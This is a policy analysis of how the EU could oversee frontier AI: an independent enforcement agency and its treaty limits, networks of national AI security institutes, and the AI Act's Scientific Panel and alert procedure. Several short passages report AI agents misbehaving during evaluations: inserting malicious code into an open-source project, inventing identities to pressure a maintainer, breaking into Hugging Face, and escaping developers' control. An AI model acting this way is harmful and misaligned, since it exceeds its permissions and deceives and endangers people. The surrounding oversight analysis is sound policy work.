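*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), by the economist Mario Mariniello of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, focuses on independence from the Commission. The Commission enforces the EU's digital laws while also negotiating trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based. Mariniello argues that fear of American tariffs could make the Commission too lenient, while the wish to help European companies could make it too harsh on their foreign competitors.

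There are plausible examples of leniency. In 2021, the Commission suspended work on a digital levy after US pressure. Media reports in 2025 said that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to delay a penalty against Google to protect a trade truce. But the Commission does not always give way. Euronews reported that the Commission fined Google €890 million while new American tariffs were looming.

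The evidence for excessive harshness is weaker. Mariniello counted how often Commission documents on digital policy used the words "protect European" and found that it rose from about four times a year between 2000 and 2019 to 48 times a year between 2020 and 2025. That suggests a change of political mood, but it doesn't show that enforcement has become harsher. In AI regulation, the danger is that the law leaves officials to judge whether a company has done enough about systemic risk, so an official who wanted to favour a European developer could be a little more demanding with an American one.

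Mariniello, writing for Bruegel, acknowledges that as of March 2026 there was no evidence that the Commission had wrongly enforced the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers competition, or the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Mariniello therefore relies partly on evidence from other fields. One study found that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Research on competition authorities links formal independence to better enforcement, though the benefit disappears when a government keeps control in practice.

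Mariniello also uses a simple game to show why an independent agency might deter threats. Suppose the EU gains 3 points from enforcing its rules and the United States loses 2. In a trade war, each side loses 5. The numbers are invented, but they fit the paper's assumptions that enforcement helps the EU more than it hurts the United States, and that the EU would lose more from a trade war than it gains from enforcement. Each cell gives the EU's result first.

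| | US retaliates | US does not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | −2, −7 | 3, −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | −5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing, whatever the United States does, and the United States does better by not retaliating. The EU's payoff is then 3 and the United States' is −2. If the United States can convince the Commission that enforcement will always bring retaliation, the Commission must choose between −2 for enforcing and 0 for not enforcing, so it backs down. With an independent agency, the Commission can no longer offer to drop the case, and retaliating would only lower the United States' payoff from −2 to −7.

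The case for independence is weakest in assuming that nobody in the EU can give way. An American government could press Parliament and the Council to change the law or cut the agency's budget. It might also accept a loss in one dispute to make its next threat more believable. The independence of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, did not stop the US State Department from threatening Britain in January 2026 after Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Mariniello argues, however, that such a threat achieves little when ministers cannot call off the investigation.

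Despite this argument, Bruegel recommends an independent authority only for the DSA. It accepts that the AI Act would be legally easier to hand over than the DMA, because much of it resembles product safety law, but considers its rules too unsettled. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models in a hurry, and the Commission proposed amendments before the whole Act applied. Moving the experts to an agency would leave the Commission with less knowledge when it might need to rewrite the law.

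In March, that was a fair reason to wait. By December the amendments had become law and the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect, so the rules are somewhat more stable. The technology is still changing, and officials will probably need to revise the law again. Mariniello does not rule out including AI later.

### A plan that would include frontier AI

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, September 2026) goes further and proposes a Digital Enforcement Agency that would take over the Commission's investigations and fines under the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the member of Parliament who criticised the Commission's enforcement that autumn, but he wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Maria Koomen is a technology and democracy analyst.

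Zenner and Koomen would build the agency out of an existing one, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU spending programmes from Brussels. They would move its programmes elsewhere and give it a new mandate under the 2028 to 2034 budget. HaDEA already has offices, accountants and a personnel department, and the Commission tends to reorganise such agencies with each long-term budget.

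The Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk. The new agency would investigate, inspect and audit their providers, and order penalties or remedies. A chair and five other full-time members would take the final decisions, and a Commission representative could attend but not vote. Teams drawn from the agency and national authorities would handle daily supervision. Zenner and Koomen estimate a total staff of 450 to 500, including about 140 for general-purpose models and data processing. About 350 of the total would come from the Commission's existing or planned enforcement teams.

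In their summary, Zenner and Koomen promise "no new EU agency" and no standalone legislative proposal, which understates the difficulty. An executive agency such as HaDEA cannot legally investigate or fine private companies, so, as they explain later in the paper, lawmakers would have to pass a founding act and amend each of the digital laws. HaDEA would supply the building and some useful administrative experience, but the new body would have little in common with it legally.

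The paper also proposes an enforcer more than a testing laboratory. For technical knowledge, it points to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research team that supports enforcement of the DSA. The Centre's experience with online platforms would help with some AI systems but would be less useful for checking whether a model can break into a power company. Zenner and Koomen would leave cybersecurity to ENISA.

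### What the EU treaties allow

An agency needs a legal basis in the EU treaties. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament and the Council to harmonise national rules so that the single market works properly. Lawmakers used it for most of the AI Act. It is less obvious whether Article 114 also allows them to create a permanent organisation, and the leading case on that question concerns ENISA.

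Britain challenged ENISA's founding regulation in Case C-217/04, arguing that an agency that gives advice does not harmonise national laws. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2006. It held that lawmakers may create a body under what is now Article 114 if the body helps countries apply harmonised rules consistently and its tasks are closely linked to those rules. An agency that tested general-purpose models to support the AI Act would fit that description well, and a general institute for AI research would fit less well. An agency could not take over national security work under Article 114.

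The Court's 1958 judgment in *Meroni* sets the basic limit on how much power lawmakers can give to such a body. The European Coal and Steel Community had delegated the calculation of a levy on scrap metal to outside bodies, and an Italian steel company challenged the levy. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, subject to supervision, but not wide discretion, because the outside body would then be making policy in its place.

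For decades this seemed to rule out powerful EU agencies. The Court relaxed the limit in January 2014, in Case C-270/12, which concerned the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Lawmakers had allowed ESMA to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the law set conditions for its use. ESMA could act only if a threat to the financial system had effects across borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. A ban expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it, and affected parties could challenge it in court.

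In 2024 lawmakers went further by creating the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, or AMLA, which will supervise 40 financial groups and can fine them. Bruegel treats this as confirmation that an agency can hold substantial enforcement powers. Some legal scholars object that judges have in effect changed the EU's constitution without a democratic decision. Zenner and Koomen cite this criticism and accept that the agency they propose would not fully escape it.

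An AI agency's legal position would depend on what it could do.

**Publishing test results** raises the fewest problems because the agency would report a finding without ordering anyone to act. The ENISA judgment supports this kind of technical help. The law would still have to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details out of public reports. It should also give the company a short period to correct factual errors, since a mistaken report could do serious damage before a court could review it.

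**Demanding access to a model** requires more, because the company would have a legal duty to obey. The Commission has this power now, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act to transfer it to an agency. Mariniello counts requests for information, tests and inspections as technical powers, and ESMA already conducts its own investigations. An agency could probably demand access lawfully if the Act specified which models it could examine, what it could ask for and how a company could appeal. It would also need the power to impose fines, or a quick way to get the Commission to do so. Otherwise a company would respond to the Commission first, because the Commission could impose a large fine and the agency could impose none.

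*Meroni* is a serious obstacle to letting an agency **order a model's withdrawal**. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate". Applying that standard means weighing the danger of a cyberattack against the model's value to millions of users, including the people defending networks. That judgement looks much more like policy than a test result does. If lawmakers only replaced "Commission" with "agency" in Article 93, a provider would have a good argument that lawmakers had delegated too much.

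Lawmakers could copy the short-selling rules instead. The agency could be allowed to suspend a model for three months if tests showed that the public version could carry out a specified kind of attack, its safeguards had failed and the Commission had not acted. But precise conditions go out of date. A law passed in early 2026 might have named a complete takeover of The Last Ones as the trigger, and several models would have met it within months. If the agency could rewrite the trigger, it would be making policy again.

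A safer design would let the Commission update the conditions through delegated acts, as it already can with the AI Act's computing threshold, and leave the agency to apply them. Alternatively, the agency could recommend withdrawal and the Commission could decide. EU medicines law works similarly, with the European Medicines Agency giving a scientific opinion and the Commission granting or refusing the authorisation. The second option would expose the final decision to political pressure again, but the Commission would have to explain publicly if it rejected its own experts' advice.

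### Delay, cost and political weight

AMLA's example suggests that a new agency takes roughly seven years to go from proposal to full operation. The Commission proposed AMLA in July 2021, and lawmakers formally established it on 26 June 2024. According to Bruegel, it should be fully operational about four years after that.

At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in 2027 would be fully operational in 2034. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to consider by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency. If the Commission waited until then to propose one, the same seven years would delay full operation to 2036. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an agency would come too late to deal with the models due next year.

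A smaller body could start sooner. ENISA started work in 2005, less than three years after it was proposed in February 2003, though it began as a modest advisory agency with a temporary mandate. An agency that only tested models would not need the detailed system that AMLA needed for supervising banks and other financial firms alongside national authorities. Staff can also start work before an agency is ready. The Commission set up a task force to recruit for AMLA, and the European Chemicals Agency began with experts from the Commission's Joint Research Centre who moved to Finland.

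The EU evaluation capacity planned for 2027 is more useful to supporters of an agency than they might expect. If the Commission owns the tests and can transfer them, the contracted evaluator could do the urgent work while lawmakers debate a permanent body. Waiting for the perfect agency would leave the EU dependent on companies' own tests into the 2030s.

Cost is a fair objection, particularly from governments that already fund their own cybersecurity agencies. Zenner and Koomen would reduce the burden by charging AI developers. The DSA allows the Commission to charge the largest online platforms a supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of worldwide annual net income. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for general-purpose models. Copying the platform fee would be a mistake, because a developer that spent heavily and reported a loss could owe nothing. A charge linked to revenue, or to the cost of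 testing each model, would be more reliable.

A new body could also duplicate the AI Office's work. Moving the office's investigators to the agency could avoid this, but the Commission would still need people who understand AI well enough to write the rules and decide which models they cover. Keeping everyone in one institution has not guaranteed cooperation either. Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office and the Commission's platform teams have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

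Governments may be harder to persuade than lawyers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a later draft of the member states' compromise on the existing office's powers, with "a few more restrictions" on the Commission. Countries that hesitated to strengthen an office inside the Commission will not easily agree to let an independent agency fine companies.

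An agency might also carry less political weight. The Commission can raise a dangerous model with the American government, change the law or connect the problem to other negotiations. A technical body could do none of this, and Mariniello warns that separate agencies can lose influence over new legislation. This is a drawback for enforcement, because the Commission's ability to make deals also exposes it to pressure, and an independent agency would give up both. Political weight matters less for testing, since the British government acted quickly on its institute's findings about Mythos Preview even though the institute cannot give orders.

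## The case for national AI security institutes working together

A full EU agency would take years to build, and national governments have been reluctant to give one money or powers. These governments can test models themselves. France set up an institute for this in 2025 and Germany in 2026, and both are in contact with counterparts abroad. If enough countries did the same and shared their results, the EU might not need its own testing body.

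Part of the argument is that assessing a country's risk can depend on secret information. A government that learns that a model can attack power grids will want to know which of its own grids are exposed. The people who can answer work for its cybersecurity agency and intelligence services, and they may not want to tell even close allies. A tester in Brussels could measure the model's abilities but would struggle to find out whether a substation in Bavaria was vulnerable to them.

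The AI Act also leaves gaps. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, points out that the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, while national security remains each member state's responsibility. A model that was unusually good at attacking equipment found only in German waterworks could alarm the German government without meeting the EU definition. The Act's rules on systemic risk also cover only general-purpose models. A national institute could examine specialised models too, such as one trained on genomes that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

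These are good reasons to have national testers, but they don't show that the EU can do without testers of its own. Pralle and colleagues want national capacity alongside EU-level cooperation. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, has published the most detailed proposal for the German institute and also expects the institute to work closely with the AI Office.

### What Britain's institute does

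Supporters of national institutes usually cite the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in early 2025. It studies the risk of AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons, as well as the risk of losing control of AI. It is part of a science ministry, not an intelligence service.

The British institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, according to *Looking Ahead*, a comparison of the institute with the AI Office (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations by then. The institute had also published a collection of ready-made tests, paid outsiders to devise new ones, and tested models before release jointly with its American counterpart. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, which makes it easier for another country to repeat its work.

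Because the UK's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, it needs companies to volunteer their unreleased models. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) attributes their willingness to the quality of the institute's research, since developers learn something from testers who are as good as their own. That is plausible, but the institute also had a prime minister who helped to recruit its first researchers, and it started before most other governments were interested, a head start that a new institute would find harder to copy than its structure.

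*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that an institute that relies on a company's goodwill could endanger its access to the next model by criticising the company too harshly. A company can also mention government testing in its own report without disclosing what the testers found, so readers may take the test as a sign of approval when the testers had serious doubts.

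Running such an institute is also risky. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. To their credit, its staff found the problem, disclosed it and set about changing their procedures. But if one of the most experienced public testers can make this mistake, a dozen new institutes running similar tests would have many more chances to make it.

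### Germany's institute, from June to December 2026

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, known as DE-AISI or AISI Deutschland. Wählisch writes that the issue had attracted wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. Germany had endorsed a commitment to support such institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

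Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger wanted an institute modelled on the British one, staffed by leading experts who could quickly test new models such as Mythos, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. The government started with a more modest "virtual" organisation, which had a core drawn from two existing agencies and no settled legal form. The Digital Ministry and the Interior Ministry share responsibility for it.

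In Germany, the national cybersecurity agency, the BSI, covers AI security, and the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, covers AI safety. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026) defines security as protecting AI systems against attack and manipulation, and safety as dealing with risks that come from the systems themselves, such as errors and unexpected behaviour.

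The most worrying recent cases fall into both categories. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, they carried out a cyberattack that their developer had not intended. BSI specialists would be the right people to work out how the agents got in, but under the German division of responsibilities, explaining why they tried would presumably fall to the Federal Network Agency. The two teams will have to work closely together on such cases, which is harder when they answer to different agencies.

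A ministry spokesperson said in early August that the nucleus of Germany's AI security institute was already operating. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, when the institute started work in Berlin with little ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The government gave no figures for staff or budget, and the two ministries had not answered a question about them when Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) appeared the next day. The BSI was already doing most of Germany's work on AI security, so without those figures it is hard to tell how much the new institute adds.

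The Digital Ministry plans a second phase in which the institute will cover more subjects and expand its capacity. The ministry has not decided on the institute's permanent legal form, and the institute might move. Saarland and Bavaria both campaigned to host it, and Saarland intends to try again. Pralle and colleagues favour keeping it in Berlin because its main job will be to advise ministries at short notice, sometimes using classified material.

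### What the German institute should cover

The National Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the scope has since widened. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), which draws on government information, describes an institute that examines cyber risks and, increasingly, loss of control over powerful systems. The August announcement also tasked the institute with assessing the opportunities of advanced AI and passing security findings to businesses and civil society.

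Biological risk is the largest open question. Bitkom wants the institute to cover it, along with cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation. Pralle and colleagues describe a similar range in the German proposals, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But neither agency in the nucleus is an obvious employer for virologists. If the second phase is slow, Germany could have an institute that is formally responsible for biological risks but has to ask the UK whether a model poses any.

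A group from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the CISPA cybersecurity centre and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg has drawn up a rival concept that would go much further. Wählisch reports that DFKI researchers want the remit to include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in fields such as employment and healthcare. Bitkom wants to leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and ethics to the authorities that already handle them.

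Bitkom has the better argument, at least for the first few years. An institute that has to examine recruitment software and hospital chatbots will have fewer people to build simulated networks, and other German authorities can examine recruitment software. The researchers are still right to worry about duplication. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, who helped develop the concept, warns that simply building another centre would add to fragmentation.

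There is more agreement on the institute's powers. Bitkom would give it no regulatory role and confine it to research and regular reports on frontier AI for the chancellery, the security council and the main ministries. Bitkom's members include nearly all the global technology companies in Germany, so it has an interest in an institute that cannot regulate them. But Pralle and colleagues reach the same conclusion without that interest, and the BSI has said publicly that the institute will not regulate or carry out market surveillance. Both proposals also favour a state-owned company, mainly to make hiring easier.

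The nucleus is hard to reconcile with that promise. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in the country and supervises product sectors that previously had no regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The BSI has its own enforcement powers under cybersecurity law. Pralle and colleagues fear that a developer might refuse confidential access because the network agency could use what it learned to ask the Commission to act against the company.

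They suggest that the institute should give the two agencies only general findings about frontier AI and withhold confidential details about particular developers. That could work once the institute has its own employees, but it would be difficult in the first phase, because the people running the test come from the agencies that are not supposed to see those details. Germany could separate a small team from its enforcement colleagues, with its own computers and a written ban on passing on company information. A developer would still have to trust that the ban would hold after a serious incident, when ministers would demand full details.

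### France and the other member states

France chose a similar structure earlier. It announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, in January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. It coordinates four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for digital science
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory
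- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who support the regulation of digital platforms.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the Economy Ministry's enterprise directorate. ANSSI is part of the secretariat, so France comes closest to having an institute inside the national security apparatus. Unlike Germany's nucleus, INESIA also has a laboratory, LNE, whose ordinary work is product testing and accurate measurement.

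No other EU country appears to have a comparable institute. Spain has an AI agency, AESIA, but it supervises compliance with the AI Act. A European network of EU members alone would therefore have two institutes, neither of them a separate legal entity. For this reason, supporters of a network nearly always include Britain in their proposals.

| | Who is responsible | Who does the work | Powers over developers |
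|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | More than 250 staff of its own | None |
| DE-AISI | Digital and Interior Ministries | BSI and Federal Network Agency | None as an institute, though both agencies enforce other rules |
| INESIA | Defence and security secretariat, Economy Ministry | ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN | None as an institute |
| AI Office | European Commission | Its own staff and contractors | Can demand access, fine companies and restrict models |

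### How a network of institutes would work

Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU already have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, France, Japan and Singapore, and the AI Office represents the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Pralle and colleagues write that Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that the German institute is to take part too.

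The network cannot order a member to test anything or to share what it finds. Thurnherr and colleagues describe how two such bodies could still work together, using Britain's institute and the AI Office as their example. Staff from both would solve some problems jointly. On other tasks, the two bodies would work separately but use compatible methods, or just keep each other informed. They would not cooperate where the information was too sensitive.

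For a new model, for example, the British institute might test for biological risks, France for cyberattacks and Germany for loss of control. Each would use methods the others had agreed to, and accept the others' results. Thurnherr and colleagues' ideas include a policy on who evaluates which systems and mutual recognition of results. Nobody has yet agreed to either on a European scale.

The main difficulty is timing. Governments want a warning before a model is released, while the company can still change the safeguards, but the network would cooperate most easily on tests done after release. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend joint evaluations mainly for models already on the market, and separate work where a test needs sensitive information or deep access to the model. This is sensible, since any institute can buy access to a released model.

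National institutes can work together to test models before release. The British institute has tested unreleased models with the American one, and Thurnherr and colleagues also mention Japan and Singapore as partners. These arrangements involved a few institutes that trusted one another, and had the developer's consent. Extending them to two dozen governments would be much harder, because each additional participant could leak a company's secrets.

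Institutes have so far learned more from the network's joint exercises about testing than about the danger of any particular model. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, for general knowledge, performance in several languages and the tendency to invent facts when summarising text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise in 2025, in which the Commission took part, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

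The finding about method matters a good deal for mutual recognition. Suppose French testers stop an agent after 10 million tokens and British testers let it continue to 100 million. The French could report that the model cannot take over a network and the British that it can, and both reports would be accurate. National institutes have to agree on details such as token limits before their governments can rely on each other's results, and they have to revise those details whenever models improve.

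Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, have instead proposed a monitoring body. Norway is not in the EU, so the initiative reaches beyond EU institutions, and it could appeal to countries that will never have an institute. The body could collect test results, incident reports and warnings and explain them to governments, but it would depend on the institutes, the developers or the AI Office to produce them.

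### What countries without an institute would get

About 25 member states would depend on others. They could read what the British institute publishes and consult the AI Office, which serves the whole EU, but they would have no right to a confidential warning from France or Germany.

Even Germany is in a weak position. Pralle and colleagues write that until Germany has built up its institute, its ability to anticipate frontier risks will depend substantially on what foreign partners are willing to share. According to CERTAIN, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. If the EU's largest economy had to wait for news from London, smaller members such as Slovenia and Latvia are unlikely to be treated better.

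A national institute's first duty is to its own government. If French testers found that a model could exploit a widely used industrial control system, they would want French operators to fix the flaw before anyone else knew about it. Keeping it secret for a few days would be defensible, but doing so for a few months would be a bad choice, since factories in Slovakia may use the same equipment.

A voluntary network could reduce the problem with a simple rule. Any institute that found a serious danger would have to send all member states a short warning within a fixed time. The warning would say which kinds of systems were at risk and what to do, without revealing how the attack worked. Governments would have to accept the rule in advance, because otherwise an institute would decide case by case whether to warn the others, under pressure from its own ministers and from a developer that had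 supplied the model in confidence.

### Several tests, or one institute for everyone

Developers may reasonably object to being tested by many institutes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) warns that AI companies could face several inconsistent access and evaluation processes if the EU's efforts diverge from those of partners such as the United States. National institutes inside the EU could add more. A company that released four models a year and gave each to five institutes would have to arrange 20 tests a year, possibly with different security rules, contracts and deadlines.

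The company would probably refuse early access to most institutes and work with the one or two it considered most useful. This would keep the burden on companies modest, but newer institutes would get the model only when it was released publicly. They would then have little chance to gain the experience that might persuade a developer to give them earlier access.

Some duplication between institutes is useful. The British institute disclosed the set-up mistake that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, but a less careful team might have missed a similar error. A second laboratory repeating part of the test would have a good chance of finding it. Thurnherr and colleagues also see value in two institutes interpreting the same results separately when the methods are uncertain.

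The cheapest arrangement would be for one country's institute to test models for all the others. Britain's is the obvious candidate because of its ability. But it answers to British ministers, and Britain is outside the EU, so the AI Office could not oblige it to examine a particular model or disclose a finding. Relying on it would make the EU somewhat less dependent on America but more dependent on Britain.

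The American institute shows how quickly such an arrangement could go wrong. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. By November 2026 it had no head, was issuing no reports and was more closely tied to the White House, according to the headline of Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026). A European government that had relied on it for early warnings would have had to find another source during the fastest year of AI progress so far.

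An institute inside the EU would be more dependable but would still face suspicion. France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. If France's INESIA found a Mistral model safe and an American competitor dangerous, officials elsewhere would want to see the evidence, however honest the testers were. Letting them inspect the records and repeat part of the test would build more trust than a declaration of mutual recognition. That requires at least one other competent institute. Having a single tester for everyone would be cheaper because no second institute would be needed, but its results would be hard to trust without one to check them.

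A reasonable compromise would be for one institute to lead on each kind of risk and a second to check a sample of its work. Somebody would have to assign the roles, settle disputes about methods and make sure that the smaller countries received the results. The AI Office could do this, since it already belongs to the network and deals with all 27 member states. It could also help national institutes get access to models, because the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate models and might choose an institute's staff if they met the conditions. But developers would then be dealing with the regulator's agents, and might be less open with that institute when it next asked for voluntary cooperation.

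A network organised in this way would be quite similar to the Commission's plan. National institutes could form a consortium and apply to provide the EU evaluation capacity, if the rules of the 2027 call allow it. INESIA and the German institute could not sign the contract in their present form, so ANSSI, the BSI or another of their member bodies would have to sign for them.

Acting on the results would also require the EU, since under the AI Act it is the Commission that has the power to take a general-purpose model off the market. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance when its institute must bring in the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office, and which authority can demand that a company fix a problem. France needs a similar procedure, and a network would need one that all its members followed.

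## The case for a scientific advisory panel without enforcement powers

The lightest option is for independent scientists to study the evidence and warn the authorities, who then decide what to do. This needs no new agency or agreement between governments. The EU already has such a body, the Scientific Panel, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. Its 60 members advise the AI Office and national authorities, but they cannot fine a company or order it to hand over documents.

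An advisory panel may attract people who would never become officials. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, both joined the Panel without having to move to Brussels.

### How the Commission chose the members

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Some of these areas are close to a tester's daily work, such as evaluating models, cyber offence and measuring the computing power used in training. Others include the security of AI companies and models' tendency to deceive people.

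The Panel advises on general-purpose models and their systemic risks, which models belong in the systemic-risk category, and how to evaluate them. It also advises on cross-border market surveillance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

The Commission also considered nationality. It aimed for one to three members from each EU country, with the same range for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. People from these countries had to make up at least four-fifths of the Panel. The Commission's list of members includes nationals of all 27 member states and 11 people from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. Latvia and Slovenia, which have no testing institute, therefore each have a national on the Panel. This does not give their governments a private source of information, because members serve in a personal capacity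 and must keep what they learn confidential.

During their renewable two-year term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They publish a declaration of their jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research funding from the past five years, and their current investments. A former OpenAI employee can therefore join, but has to declare the connection.

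These rules deal well with AI developers but less well with the organisations that test models. Panel member Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the AI Office's consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Few people know how to test these models, so excluding everyone with such ties would be a mistake. But members should stand aside when the Panel advises on tests their own organisations might be paid to run.

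The Panel is also less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The AI Act forbids members from taking instructions from anyone, but the Commission selects them, appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and decides whether to renew their terms. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the Panel's rules of procedure.

### The qualified alert, step by step

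The Panel can warn the AI Office about a model by issuing a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains the grounds for an alert, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

1. Members must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. They can start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
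2. They write the alert, which must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the reasons for concern.
3. At least a simple majority of the Panel must approve it, which means 31 of the 60 members.
4. The Panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure system, and can correct or withdraw it later.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require measures from the provider. If it asks the Panel for more details, the two weeks do not start until it has them.
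6. If the office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints three Panel members to advise on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The Commission must consider an alert and reach a decision, but it does not have to act against the company. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, as it should be for a warning. The Panel only has to give the AI Office good grounds to investigate whether a model is dangerous, not prove that it is.

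The second ground could be particularly useful for a model trained with less computing power than the legal threshold. If published tests showed that such a model was as good at breaking into networks as the leading models, the Panel could send an alert. The Commission could then designate the model as having systemic risk, and the extra duties in Article 55 would apply to its developer.

The procedure is weakest when the AI Office decides not to act. If the office refuses to request information on the Panel's behalf, it must give the Panel its reasons, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The regulation also requires the secretariat to publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but does not mention alerts. Thirty-one scientists could warn that a model was dangerous, and the public might never learn of the warning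 or why officials disagreed. The Commission could fix this by promising to publish a short explanation whenever it closes an alert, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

### What the Panel had done by December 2026

As of early December, the Panel does not appear to have issued an alert or a formal opinion. Its main known contribution to enforcement is a set of questions. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Members also discussed the prospect of AI systems improving themselves and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

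Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked for details of each escape and what the companies had changed since. The panel's questions were probably more useful than an alert would have been, because the AI Office already knew about the most serious incidents and needed to know what to ask.

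The Panel first met in person on 23 November, less than six months after its members were appointed. They were still defining their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That pace is not unreasonable for people with other jobs, but it is slow compared with the progress of the models they are supposed to watch, which had become too capable for one of Britain's main cyber tests within months.

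### How the Advisory Forum differs

The Commission appointed a second advisory body, the Advisory Forum, on the same day. Its 174 members come from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies. The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on a wide range of subjects, such as technical standards and practical problems in applying the AI Act.

The Forum brings together people with different interests, while the Panel is supposed to keep commercial interests out. The Forum elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, is co-chair for the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, is co-chair for the commercial members.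 Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice.

The Forum is therefore a good place to learn whether a new rule would be unworkable for a small business, but a poor one for deciding whether an unreleased model can help someone make a virus. It also cannot issue qualified alerts. ENISA has a permanent role in the Forum, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It has no equivalent place on the Panel, whose members all serve as individuals, so ENISA and the Panel would need a separate arrangement to share technical warnings.

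The heads of the two bodies have at least begun to talk to each other. The Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, spoke at the Forum's November meeting. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera briefed the member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

### The joint statement of 16 November

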